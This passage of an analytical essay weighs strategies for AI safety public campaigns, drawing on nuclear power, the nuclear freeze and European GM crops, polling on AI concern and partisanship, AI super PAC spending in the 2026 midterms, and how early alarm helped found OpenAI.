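Instead of a broad movement, Leicht proposes a variety of organizations that each speak for one constituency or work on one issue. His example is Encode, a youth advocacy group that has made progress with legislation on child sexual abuse material. Other groups could speak for workers about jobs, or for artists about copyright. A single-issue group is harder to capture. If it isn't known mainly for AI safety, a scandal in the group also does less harm to AI safety research and policy organizations. Leicht thinks such groups could still provide "cloud cover and political muscle" from one policy fight to the next.

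The coalition that defeated the moratorium was largely of this kind. Companion chatbots, a frequent target of narrow campaigns about children, were the most active area of state AI law in 2026. But a group that exists to protect children or artists has no particular reason to draft a rule on catastrophic risk, so someone else has to propose one, as Secure AI, the companies and a few legislators did in Illinois.

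Leicht's own warning about manufactured support also applies to his proposal. He says senior officials in Trump's administration already watch where AI safety money goes and readily dismiss advice they can link to the major funders. If those funders paid for a parents' group in the hope of slowing AI, the group's opponents could dismiss the parents in the same way. The approach is safer with existing groups that want a measure for their own reasons.

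McCoy wants to work with many of the same people, but he would bring safety advocates into a lasting alliance with them. Leicht would keep the groups separate so that none has to answer for the others.

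## What nuclear power, the nuclear freeze and genetically modified crops show

Critics and supporters of public campaigns against AI both cite nuclear power. The AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that exaggerated fears had stifled nuclear power, and that millions of people had died early from the air pollution of other energy sources. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* presents the same history as encouraging, and counts nuclear power among the technologies that existing institutions have paused for a long time.

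Strategists can easily pick a precedent that suits their conclusion. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) argues that people remember the dangerous weapons that governments built and forget the ones they abandoned, including most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that states undertook or considered. This makes restraint look rarer than it has been. Studies of protest, by contrast, can make success look more common than it is, because researchers are more likely to write about movements that won something. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It finds the comparison useful for ruling out ideas and for making bold ones possible to discuss, even where nuclear policies would not work for AI.

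Charlie Harrison, a researcher who has taken part in AI protests, estimated the influence of past movements in *Efficacy of AI activism: have we ever said no?* Each estimate is the probability of an outcome with the protests minus its probability without them. Harrison spent only a few hours on most cases, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the protests, so the estimates are useful mainly for comparing one case with another.

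### American reactors before and after Three Mile Island

American utilities ordered 41 nuclear reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978, according to Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. Orders had therefore fallen before March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, though many people believe that the accident, and the protest movement it strengthened, ended the growth of American nuclear power. The energy researchers Jonathan Koomey and Nate Hultman found in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?* that about 40% of all cancellations came before 1979, and that utilities eventually canceled every reactor ordered after 1973.

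Electricity demand grew by about 7% a year until the 1973 oil shock, and by about 3% a year afterward. Utilities like to have 15% to 20% more capacity than they need at peak demand. By 1975 they had 35% more, so they had little use for new plants of any kind. Interest rates reached about 20% around the time of the accident. Builders had also started many reactors with as little as a tenth of the design finished, which made overruns likely.

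The effects of protest and economics are hard to separate, though, because delays add to interest costs. Time reported that safety and environmental concerns had stretched the average building time from seven years to twelve. At 10% interest, a borrowed dollar grows to a debt of $1.95 after seven years and $3.14 after twelve. A lawsuit or new safety rule that delayed a project could therefore do much more financial damage in 1979 than when interest rates were low. A Virginia utility that canceled two reactors in 1977 cited weak demand, labor problems, environmentalists' interventions and tighter federal controls, according to Power Magazine.

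The Heritage Foundation's *Competitive Nuclear Energy Investment* puts most of the blame on regulation. Koomey and Hultman accept that the rules written after the accident raised costs for plants already under construction, but think the other causes together did more to prevent new orders. The timing supports them, and hostility probably deepened a collapse that was already under way and made it harder to reverse.

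The effect has lasted, although nuclear power stopped growing rather than disappearing. It has supplied about 19% of American electricity since the late 1980s, and the protesters' most famous target, the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, opened despite them. Alex Pfeiffer, a former Trump aide, compares opponents of data centers to the anti-nuclear movement in the Washington Examiner's *We've seen the data center hysterics before* (2026). He argues that the country lost its suppliers and skilled workers during the long gap in construction, so its next reactors, in Georgia, ran years late and billions of dollars over budget.

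Some of the resulting rules did address the real danger. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* argues that activists had to learn each plant's specific faults to oppose it credibly, and that the industry's safety culture began with the activists. But a rule that makes reactors safer and more expensive can still cause deaths if utilities burn coal instead. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* cites a National Research Council study, which estimated that if coal plants had replaced all 104 American reactors in 2005, the extra air pollution would have killed thousands of people a year.

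### Germany's exit and the deaths from coal

Germany is a better test of what hostility can do, because the economics of its reactors did not change just before the government closed them. Protests against nuclear sites began there in the 1970s and helped create the Green Party. The Greens entered government in 1998 and negotiated a plan to close every reactor by about 2022. Angela Merkel's government later postponed the last closures into the 2030s. In March 2011, a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. An estimated 250,000 Germans protested in the following days and weeks, and Merkel, whose party faced state elections, suspended the postponement almost immediately. Eight of the seventeen reactors closed for good that year, and the last ones closed in April 2023.

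Harrison estimates that protest raised the probability of this outcome by 10 to 30 percentage points. The estimate may be too low if it leaves out the decades of campaigning that produced the Greens and their original plan. Fukushima frightened people in many countries, but Germany also had a party with real power that had been waiting to act on such an event.

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) estimated the cost of closing the country's reactors. It used a model trained on hourly data to predict how much each German power plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. Germany's coal plants produced about as much in 2017 as in 2010, because wind and solar power had grown quickly, but they would have produced less with the reactors running. The early version put the cost at about $12 billion a year, mostly from 1,100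 additional deaths a year due to air pollution, as Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) reported. The version published in 2022 lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion. Jarvis and colleagues concluded that even at the lower figure, policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. In a 2015 survey, more than 81% of Germans still supported the phase-out.

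Ng's figure of millions of deaths would require a much larger effect than the one in Germany. The closest support comes from a preliminary study of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) estimates that the slowdown in reactor building after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, 141 million of them in the United States, though the three economists warn against taking the global total literally. The American figure is especially doubtful because US utilities had placed their last reactor order eight years before Chernobyl. The industry seemed to be growing in the 1980s because reactors ordered long before were still opening.

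Makarin and colleagues have stronger evidence on who used the public's fear. After Chernobyl, but not before, members of Congress who received more money from fossil fuel companies voted against nuclear power more often. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power, but spoke no more than others about other public safety issues. Fossil fuel interests could profit from the fear without creating it. Hostility to nuclear power also made it more dangerous in one respect. Makarin and colleagues found that, with fewer new reactors opening, old ones ran past their planned retirement dates and were more likely to have accidents.

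### The nuclear freeze

Opponents of a reactor could win by getting a government to refuse or withdraw permission. The nuclear freeze campaign had a harder task, because it needed two rival governments to sign an agreement. Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher, wrote its founding statement, which peace groups published in April 1980. The statement called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

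The nuclear freeze campaign grew much larger than any campaign on AI so far. The historian Lawrence Wittner describes it in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed a freeze. On June 12, nearly a million people rallied in New York, by Wittner's count, although *Calling to Halt* puts the crowd at about three-quarters of a million. That fall the freeze won in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot. The state and local votes together covered about a third of the American electorate. In five polls taken in 1983, support averaged 72%.

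The nuclear freeze campaign did not produce a freeze. The House passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate defeated a similar one. President Ronald Reagan, who opposed the idea, won re-election in 1984 and never negotiated a freeze. Some allies had seen early that the movement lacked a clear next step. Time's *Flush with success, antinuclear groups still lack direction* quoted Ezekiel Emanuel, then a medical student, as saying that the movement had to work one out. Press coverage fell quickly after 1983, and the campaign dwindled.

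Wittner nevertheless thinks the freeze campaign succeeded indirectly. In April 1982, shortly after senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying in public that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". His national security adviser later told Wittner that the White House had seen the campaign as a threat to its weapons program and to the 1984 election. In the fall of 1983 Reagan told the secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in Moscow in 1985, often met Western disarmament campaigners and credited antiwar movements with influencing his thinking. In 1987 he and Reagan signed a treaty that eliminated their medium-range missiles.

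Other historians give the leaders more credit. Paul Lettow's *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005) argues that Reagan wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons long before the freeze campaign existed. Reagan also proposed eliminating medium-range missiles in November 1981, before the campaign peaked, though large protests were already under way in Western Europe. The remark to the secretary of state is the best evidence for Wittner, because Reagan made it in private and connected his idea to arms control remaining a public issue. Turning the idea into a treaty still required a willing Soviet leader. In line with this, Harrison estimates that protest added 20 to 40 percentage points to the probability that Reagan would change course, but only 5 to 15 points to the probability of the treaties.

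The number of nuclear warheads worldwide kept rising until 1986 and then fell steeply. The treaties went further than the freeze campaign had asked, since they removed weapons instead of freezing their number, and they addressed the danger that people feared. The 1987 treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2019.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Genetically modified (GM) crops carry genes that scientists have altered or inserted, often to make the plants resist pests or weedkillers. Among these cases, protest seems to have mattered most in Europe's rejection of GM crops. Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours studying that case for *Go mobilize? Lessons from GM protests for pausing AI*, far longer than on the others, and credits protest with 30 to 50 points.

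Activists had questioned genetically modified (GM) crops since the 1980s without interesting many people. The first GM crops arrived in Europe in March 1996, the same month as a scare over mad cow disease, which people can catch from infected beef. A year later scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep. The scare and the cloning made people uneasy about what scientists and farmers were doing to nature, though neither had any logical connection with GM food. From 1996 to 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

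Several governments then banned crops that the European Union had approved. Between March 1998 and the spring of 1999, campaigners got all the major supermarkets to remove GM ingredients from their products. In June 1999 five countries refused to approve any new GM crops, which was enough to block all approvals because each one needed the consent of most member states. Harrison dates the resulting moratorium from 1999 to 2002, but the EU approved no new GM crop between late 1998 and 2004.

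The protests were small, and Harrison found none in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people. The activists had other advantages, such as Green parties in several governments and allies among farmers, consumer groups and churches. They also had an easy target, since GM food offered shoppers little beyond slightly lower prices. Europeans were much more willing to accept similar genetic techniques in medicine, where they could see a benefit.

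The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the moratorium at the World Trade Organization in 2003. In 2006 a panel ruled that the EU had unduly delayed approvals, but it did not decide whether the crops were safe. The EU had by then begun approving crops again, and the ruling did little to increase GM farming in Europe. In 2018 European farmers grew about 100,000 hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. Hostility almost completely stopped GM farming in Europe for decades, but the technology spread elsewhere and Europe kept importing GM products.

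Europe adopted its rules on genetically modified (GM) crops without proof that the crops were dangerous. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no good evidence that the GM crops on the market were riskier to human health than conventional ones. Strategists who believe AI is dangerous may find it encouraging that Europeans acted without waiting for a disaster. But the case also shows that a campaign can succeed whether or not its fears are justified.

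### What transfers to AI

The table compares the three cases with frontier AI on the features that seem to have mattered most.

| | Nuclear power | Nuclear freeze | GM crops in Europe | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could officials stop it by refusing approval? | Yes | No | Yes | Data centers, often; training, no |
| Who made it? | Utilities and a few suppliers | Two superpowers | A few seed companies | A few companies, with many others able to copy |
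| Military value | Low | Very high | Very low | High |
| Had the feared harm happened? | Yes, after Chernobyl | Yes, in 1945 | No | Hacking by AI agents, but no catastrophe |

Much of the difference in results came from the fact that reactors and GM crops needed official approval, so hostile voters only had to make officials hesitate. The nuclear freeze campaign had no such approval to block, and it failed to achieve its goal even though it was more popular than either of the other campaigns had been at first. A pause on training frontier models would face the same problem as the freeze. Data centers do need approval, so blocking one is more like blocking a reactor.

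European countries also had an advantage that American states lack. Each government could ban a crop at home, and several together could block a weak rule for the whole EU. Harrison found that companies facing different bans in different countries came to support stricter common rules. American AI companies also dislike rules that vary by state, but Congress can override state laws, so they have had reason to seek weak federal rules.

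AI is also harder to contain once it exists. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts nuclear fission, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which are easy to copy once a developer releases their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Chips are the closest equivalent of uranium, but Hatz reports that they emit no radiation that would help inspectors find them, and that controls on chips cannot recall a model people have already copied. Frontier development is more like nuclear power, since it still needs large sites and a few companies do most of it. Public hostility could therefore block a new frontier model more easily than it could remove one already released.

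These campaigns took years to succeed, which is a reason not to rely on them as precedents for AI. Europe's turn against GM crops took about three years from the first scare, and the freeze campaign began seven years before the 1987 treaty. Germany's last reactor closed more than four decades after the protests there began. If the length of the software tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about 35-fold in three years. An AI campaign as fast as the European one could win restrictions only after the systems its supporters feared had been built. One reader of Harrison's work argued that people were already using most of these technologies when they decided to restrict them, and that waiting that long may be too late for a system capable of escaping human control.

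Because AI has military value, the nuclear freeze is a closer precedent than GM crops for any lasting pause. European governments could give up GM crops without fearing that a rival would gain power over them. In the 1940s, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, according to one of the studies that Hatz reviewed. The same study argues that a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and saw an interest in restraint. Pressure on Washington alone might produce a short American pause, which Harrison thought possible in 2023 because the United States controlled so much of the necessary hardware.

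Ng's warning about the harm done by misplaced fear is harder to apply to AI. The German study could conclude that the nuclear exit was a mistake because researchers can estimate both the deaths from coal and the risk of a reactor accident. Doing the same for AI would require a probability of catastrophe, which is what Ng and the safety movement disagree about. Someone who puts that probability at 10% has no reason to think fear of AI is exaggerated in the way fear of reactors was. But even they have to consider what would happen if a campaign stopped an AI from being built. Coal replaced nuclear power in Germany, and stopping an AI could leave people using a less careful company's model or delay the cure for a disease.

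## Whether public alarm lasts and stays out of party politics

The campaigns against nuclear power and GM crops took years to succeed, so a similar campaign against AI would need the public to stay worried for years. Critics doubt that it will. People can stop paying attention or stop worrying. Alarm can also undergo partisan sorting, in which one party's supporters come to share it and the other's come to reject it. Sorting may leave as many people alarmed as before, but one party then has a reason to block whatever the other proposes.

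### The issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs described fading in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay on public concern about the environment. Downs argued that attention to many social problems goes through five stages:

1. The problem exists and may alarm experts, but the public hasn't noticed it.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
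3. People learn how much a solution would cost and who would have to make sacrifices.
4. Some people become discouraged or bored, others avoid thinking about the problem, and a newer issue takes its place.
5. The public pays little attention, apart from brief revivals, but the agencies and laws created earlier keep working.

Downs thought a problem was likely to follow this course if most people didn't suffer from it, if its causes also benefited many people or a powerful few, and if it wasn't exciting enough to hold attention. AI meets the first two conditions fairly well. Few Americans live beside a data center, and many like using chatbots. Catastrophic risk is an extreme case of the first condition, since nobody suffers from a catastrophe before it happens. The third condition fits AI less well, because new models and hacks keep making dramatic news.

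The fifth stage is encouraging for campaigners. The United States created its Environmental Protection Agency and passed the Clean Air Act in 1970, and both outlasted the enthusiasm that produced them. A short period of alarm may therefore be enough if someone has a good law ready. A pause in AI development would be harder to preserve than a pollution limit, because companies would gain more from ending it as chips and algorithms improved.

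### How climate change divided the parties

American concern about climate change has split by party, and it has also faded and recovered twice. In Gallup's polls, the share of adults who worried "a great deal" about global warming fell from 40% in 2000 to 26% in 2004. It rose to 41% in 2007, fell to 25% in 2011 after a deep recession, and reached 45% in 2017.

The division between the parties has lasted longer. In 1997, roughly half of Democrats and half of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats and two-fifths of Republicans said so. In a 2020 Pew survey, 78% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans called climate change a top priority for the government.

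Moderate leaders in both parties didn't prevent climate change from becoming a partisan issue. In 2008, the Republican presidential nominee, John McCain, and his Democratic opponent, Barack Obama, both supported a national limit on greenhouse gas emissions. The House passed such a limit in 2009 with only eight Republican votes, and the Senate never voted on it.

Better information didn't prevent a partisan divide over climate change either. McCright and Dunlap found in *The Politicization of Climate Change* (2011) that more educated Democrats were more concerned about climate change, but that this relationship was weaker or even reversed among Republicans. Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins concluded in *Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2012) that signals from political leaders and advocacy groups affected public concern much more than scientific information did. If AI follows the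 same pattern, a campaign that informs the public could still widen the gap between the parties.

### Whether concern about AI has faded

The longest useful series of polls on AI comes from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. Since 2021 Pew has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

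| Year | All adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 41 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 43 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 59 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 56 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 52 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 47 |

Concern jumped between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT became popular, and then stayed almost level for three years. After 2023, it fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64, but a 13-point rise among those under 30 offset that decline. On Gallup's question about harm, concern dipped in 2025 but had recovered by 2026.

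Pew's last survey ended on June 28, 2026, before Coxon's resignation and the AI cyberattacks of that summer. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, based on a poll from September 18 to 21, suggests that alarm was growing. Navigator Research's polls suggest that some of the change was brief. Favorable views of AI fell from 49% in a survey published by early February to well below that in September, but by October they had recovered more than half of the loss.

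People can like AI more without fearing it less, though. In September, 63% of respondents to a Politico poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, according to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). Well before that, YouGov found that 77% worried AI could eventually threaten humanity, according to *A Populist Backlash Over AI is Brewing in America* (Lissner, 2026). The two questions are worded too differently to show a decline, but September's alarm evidently didn't create this fear.

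Downs was writing about attention, so a steady level of concern doesn't refute him. On the strictest measures of salience, very few voters named AI as their top issue even in the autumn of 2026, so attention hadn't risen enough to fall much. But Reason argues that almost nobody would have named data centers as the country's top issue in 2024, and 3% did in October. By that measure, attention was still rising when the election came.

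### Whether the parties are moving apart

Republicans used to worry more about AI than Democrats did. According to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, concern fell by nine points among Republicans and rose by five among Democrats between 2023 and 2025, closing the gap. In February 2026, Republicans and Democrats still held largely the same views, according to RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* (2026).

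Later polls showed larger differences on some questions. University of Massachusetts researchers asked about local data centers in August and reported the results in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). YouGov asked how serious AI's risks were. *Trump and AI*, a September poll of 1,007 likely voters, covered both priorities and the president.

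| Date | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | More concerned than excited | 46% | 59% |
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% |
| August 2026 | Oppose a data center in their community | 76% | 52% |
| September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| September 2026 | Prioritize safety over innovation | 80% | 73% |
| September 2026 | Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI | 86% | 18% |

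Only the first two rows repeat a question, so the table can't show how fast the gap has grown since 2025. In the table, the parties nearly agree that safety should come first, and most Republicans oppose a data center near their homes. The parties disagree much more about how serious the danger is, and most of all about Trump. In October the Associated Press reported that people in both parties still worried about AI.

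Some of the apparent partisan sorting may reflect what people think of whoever holds power. Democrats have become more skeptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. That could reverse under a Democratic president. Attitudes to individual companies also depend on the companies' politics. OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, Axios (2026) reported. The gap between the parties was only one point for Anthropic, which had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

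Voters don't clearly favor either party on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that Republicans had a small advantage on the issue in a mid-September *New York Times*/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats.

Politicians have split along party lines on AI mainly over data centers. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress from 1, for AI skeptics, to 5, for boosters. On data centers, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The parties were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. If voters follow politicians, as they did on climate change, a campaign about data centers is more likely to divide them by party than one about safety.

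Competition with China could also divide Republicans and Democrats. In the Politico poll, respondents were split on whether to slow AI development if that meant falling behind China, and Trump's voters were especially likely to care about staying ahead. A Republican may therefore fear AI as much as a Democrat does and still oppose a pause.

### What the money bought in the 2026 midterms

The midterms were the first general election in which AI-focused political committees spent heavily. Gage, using Transformer's tracker of federal filings, puts their spending at $72.3 million. The pro-industry side spent $27.9 million, and safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million, about 60% more. In *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Stan (2026) cites a different tracker's total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

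Much of the money went to one primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's frontier AI law, ran for Congress with support from Public First, a network funded largely by Anthropic. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. The two networks together spent $21.3 million on the race, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence that voters opposed regulation.

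By late October, only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future backed a candidate in three of these races, all Republicans, and all three lost. It spent the most, $4.8 million, on Darline Graham, the senator from South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". The other two were Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. Most of its other candidates won, but nearly all of them had safe seats. Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent and said it would return for the 2028 elections.

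Public First supported candidates in both parties because it wanted both to take up AI safety. All four Democrats that Gage lists won: Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener in California. Of the five Republicans, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. One of the losing Republicans, Scott Singer, ran in the Florida district where the Democrat Jared Moskowitz won with support from Leading the Future, which is funded by the AI industry.

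The populist groups spent against candidates they considered too close to the industry. Tomorrow Together targeted six candidates and Guardrails Alliance targeted five, with both opposing Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. All ten candidates lost. Two of them, Flint and Buckhout, are also among Leading the Future's three losses.

### Why the Democratic wave hides the cause

Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and predicting by party alone gets eight of Public First's nine results right. Nine of the ten people the populists targeted were Republicans. If each of those nine had an 80% chance of losing without the populists' involvement, and their races were independent, all nine would lose about 13% of the time. The true chance would be higher, because races are not independent in a wave election, when the same national mood hurts every Republican.

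The wave also had obvious causes besides AI. The president's party usually loses seats in a midterm, and Trump's approval was already low a year earlier, as Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* noted. The tenth target, Jimmy Gomez of California, is more interesting because he was a Democrat who lost in a Democratic year, but one race isn't enough to show that the spending against him caused his defeat.

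Counts of winners and losers mislead in other ways. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency committee, advertised a success rate of about 92%. Molly White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the committee had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Newsweek found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost were AI boosters, but this means little without knowing what share of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters.

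Some writers nevertheless think the backlash helped Democrats. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, points to a surprise Democratic win in southern New Jersey. The Massachusetts researchers suggest that Republicans suffered from their ties to an unpopular industry. Their survey shows that people opposed data centers but doesn't show that this changed votes.

Democrats ran ads against technology companies or data centers in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races, according to a count quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant 2026). The magazine *Reason* reports that Democrats whose ads emphasized data centers tended to do worse than those whose ads didn't. It suggests this was because Republicans had also turned against data centers, which left Democrats little to attack. Democrats in harder districts may also have been more likely to try the message.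 Either way, these results provide no evidence that attacking AI won seats.

The local ballot measures are better evidence of what voters thought, because they put data centers to a vote without a party label. Mills reported that Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted on limits on data centers. Congress, by contrast, had split by party on the issue.

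### The charge that public support is manufactured

Leicht argues that large donations would also invite political opponents to call an AI safety movement "astroturfed," even though much of the public's concern is real. Support is astroturfed when organizers have paid to make it look like a spontaneous grassroots movement.

The argument depends on what a politician learns from hearing from voters. Suppose that 5,000 people write to a senator about AI, and the senator's staff assume that each person who writes unprompted speaks for 20 others who stay silent. The staff would then estimate that there are 100,000 silent sympathizers. If they discover that a campaign recruited 4,000 of the writers, they can extrapolate from only the other 1,000, and the estimate falls to 20,000. If they can't tell which letters were spontaneous, they may discount them all.

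Supporters of movement-building reply that votes count no matter who prompted them, so the 4,000 recruits can still vote against the senator. Leicht answers that politicians care more about the wider public mood than about a few thousand votes. That is true of a small movement, but one that recruited enough voters to decide elections could influence politicians even if it didn't reflect the wider mood.

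Politicians also have evidence of public concern that didn't come from a campaign. Pew and Gallup choose their own respondents, and people vote on local measures in secret. There is more of this evidence now than when Leicht wrote in September 2025, which makes the concern harder to dismiss as fake. But it doesn't show that the public supports a particular safety law, so a lobbyist who claims that it does can still be accused of faking public support.

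In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that had spent on the race, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", Fortune (2026) reported. He agreed with much of what Public First wanted, but he treated its support for Bores as one company's side of a commercial fight. Bores viewed the spending more favorably and told The Intercept that it had helped to "elevate the issue of AI".

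### Bipartisan messaging or taking a side

PauseAI has a strong reason to appeal to both American parties because its main demand is an international treaty, which the US Senate must approve by a two-thirds majority. Neither party normally has that many seats. A pause would also have to survive changes of government. PauseAI's American branch accepts members with any worry about AI, so a conservative parent and a union organizer can support the same demand without agreeing on much else.

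Sanders's moratorium worried some safety advocates for this reason. One warned, reasonably given the climate polls, that opponents would use it to portray all AI regulation as left-wing environmentalism, and that supporters of every later proposal would have to overcome that association.

Populists who favor the Democrats think it is too late to stay neutral between the parties. Gage describes their aim as making the industry's money toxic and making Democrats the party that stands up to the industry. Trump has rejected slowing AI down, and his party controls the White House until 2029. On this view, if a campaign praises and blames both parties equally, it hides from voters who is blocking the laws it wants. Public First's mostly failed effort to elect friendly Republicans can be read as support for this view.

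But those Republicans lost in a year when Republicans in general did badly, so their defeats are weak evidence about whether a Republican can win on AI safety. The populists have not been entirely partisan. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that the group targeted candidates of both parties, including Gomez. A campaign can take positions on what party leaders do and still be neutral between the parties. For example, it can oppose Trump's AI policy by name and support Republicans such as Hawley when they break with him.

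Campaigners also have limited control over whether AI becomes a partisan issue. Republican voters will hear about AI from Trump and his successors far more often than from PauseAI. Andrew Mamo, the Democratic adviser, says that governors of both parties, including Greg Abbott in Texas and Josh Shapiro in Pennsylvania, became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. If other Republican leaders followed Abbott, they would do more to keep the issue bipartisan than any campaign's choice of wording.

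## How public alarm could speed AI up

Even if public alarm lasts, it could backfire by making people build AI faster. Critics have suggested that warnings could persuade ambitious people that AI is worth building, intensify a race with China, or provoke the industry into political spending. They have also suggested that careless attacks on AI could turn bystanders into its supporters, and that hostility could keep governments and laboratories from cooperating on safety.

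### How fear of AI helped create OpenAI

In early 2015, Sam Altman wrote in a blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He recommended the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and called on governments to regulate the technology. On May 25 he told Elon Musk by email that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If somebody was going to build it anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, and by December the two had launched OpenAI.

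The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' messages. In June, Altman proposed that the laboratory create "the first general AI", with safety as a "first-class requirement". He also suggested delaying a letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way, and Musk agreed. Altman had called for regulation that year, but he now put building the technology first.

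Musk gave a blunter account when his lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in 2026. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist,'" he testified, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. By his account, Google co-founder Page had said it would be fine for AI to wipe out humans as long as the AI survived. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The jury sided with OpenAI, but the verdict didn't settle anyone's motives, because the defense had argued that Musk sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The founders' emails are better evidence because they were written before the falling-out. In February 2016, Musk told co-founder Greg Brockman that Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, was causing him "extreme mental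 stress".

OpenAI added a competitor to a field that Google led, and the two were soon bidding for the same researchers. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team, and the next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. A few weeks later, a correspondent whose name is blacked out warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to share its work openly "may increase the risk to the world". Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, replied that OpenAI could become less open as it got closer to building AI. That addressed the concern about openness, but OpenAI would still add to the competition.

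A commenter on LessWrong defended the early warnings about AI by arguing that, without them, the leading laboratories might have been financial firms or technology companies less interested in safety. If that is right, alarm may have brought powerful AI sooner but led more careful organizations to develop it.

Mass alarm in 2026 is unlikely to have the same effect, because AI is already well known. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2025), Altman recalled that "it's impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014" and that people were afraid even to talk to him about it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual work.) In those conditions, a warning that reached a few rich or talented people could lead them to start a laboratory. By September 2025, companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI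 infrastructure, according to the industry press release reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). Investors are now unlikely to first learn of AI's potential from a protest. Governments or armed forces in countries without a frontier laboratory might be exceptions, since they could still decide that they needed one.

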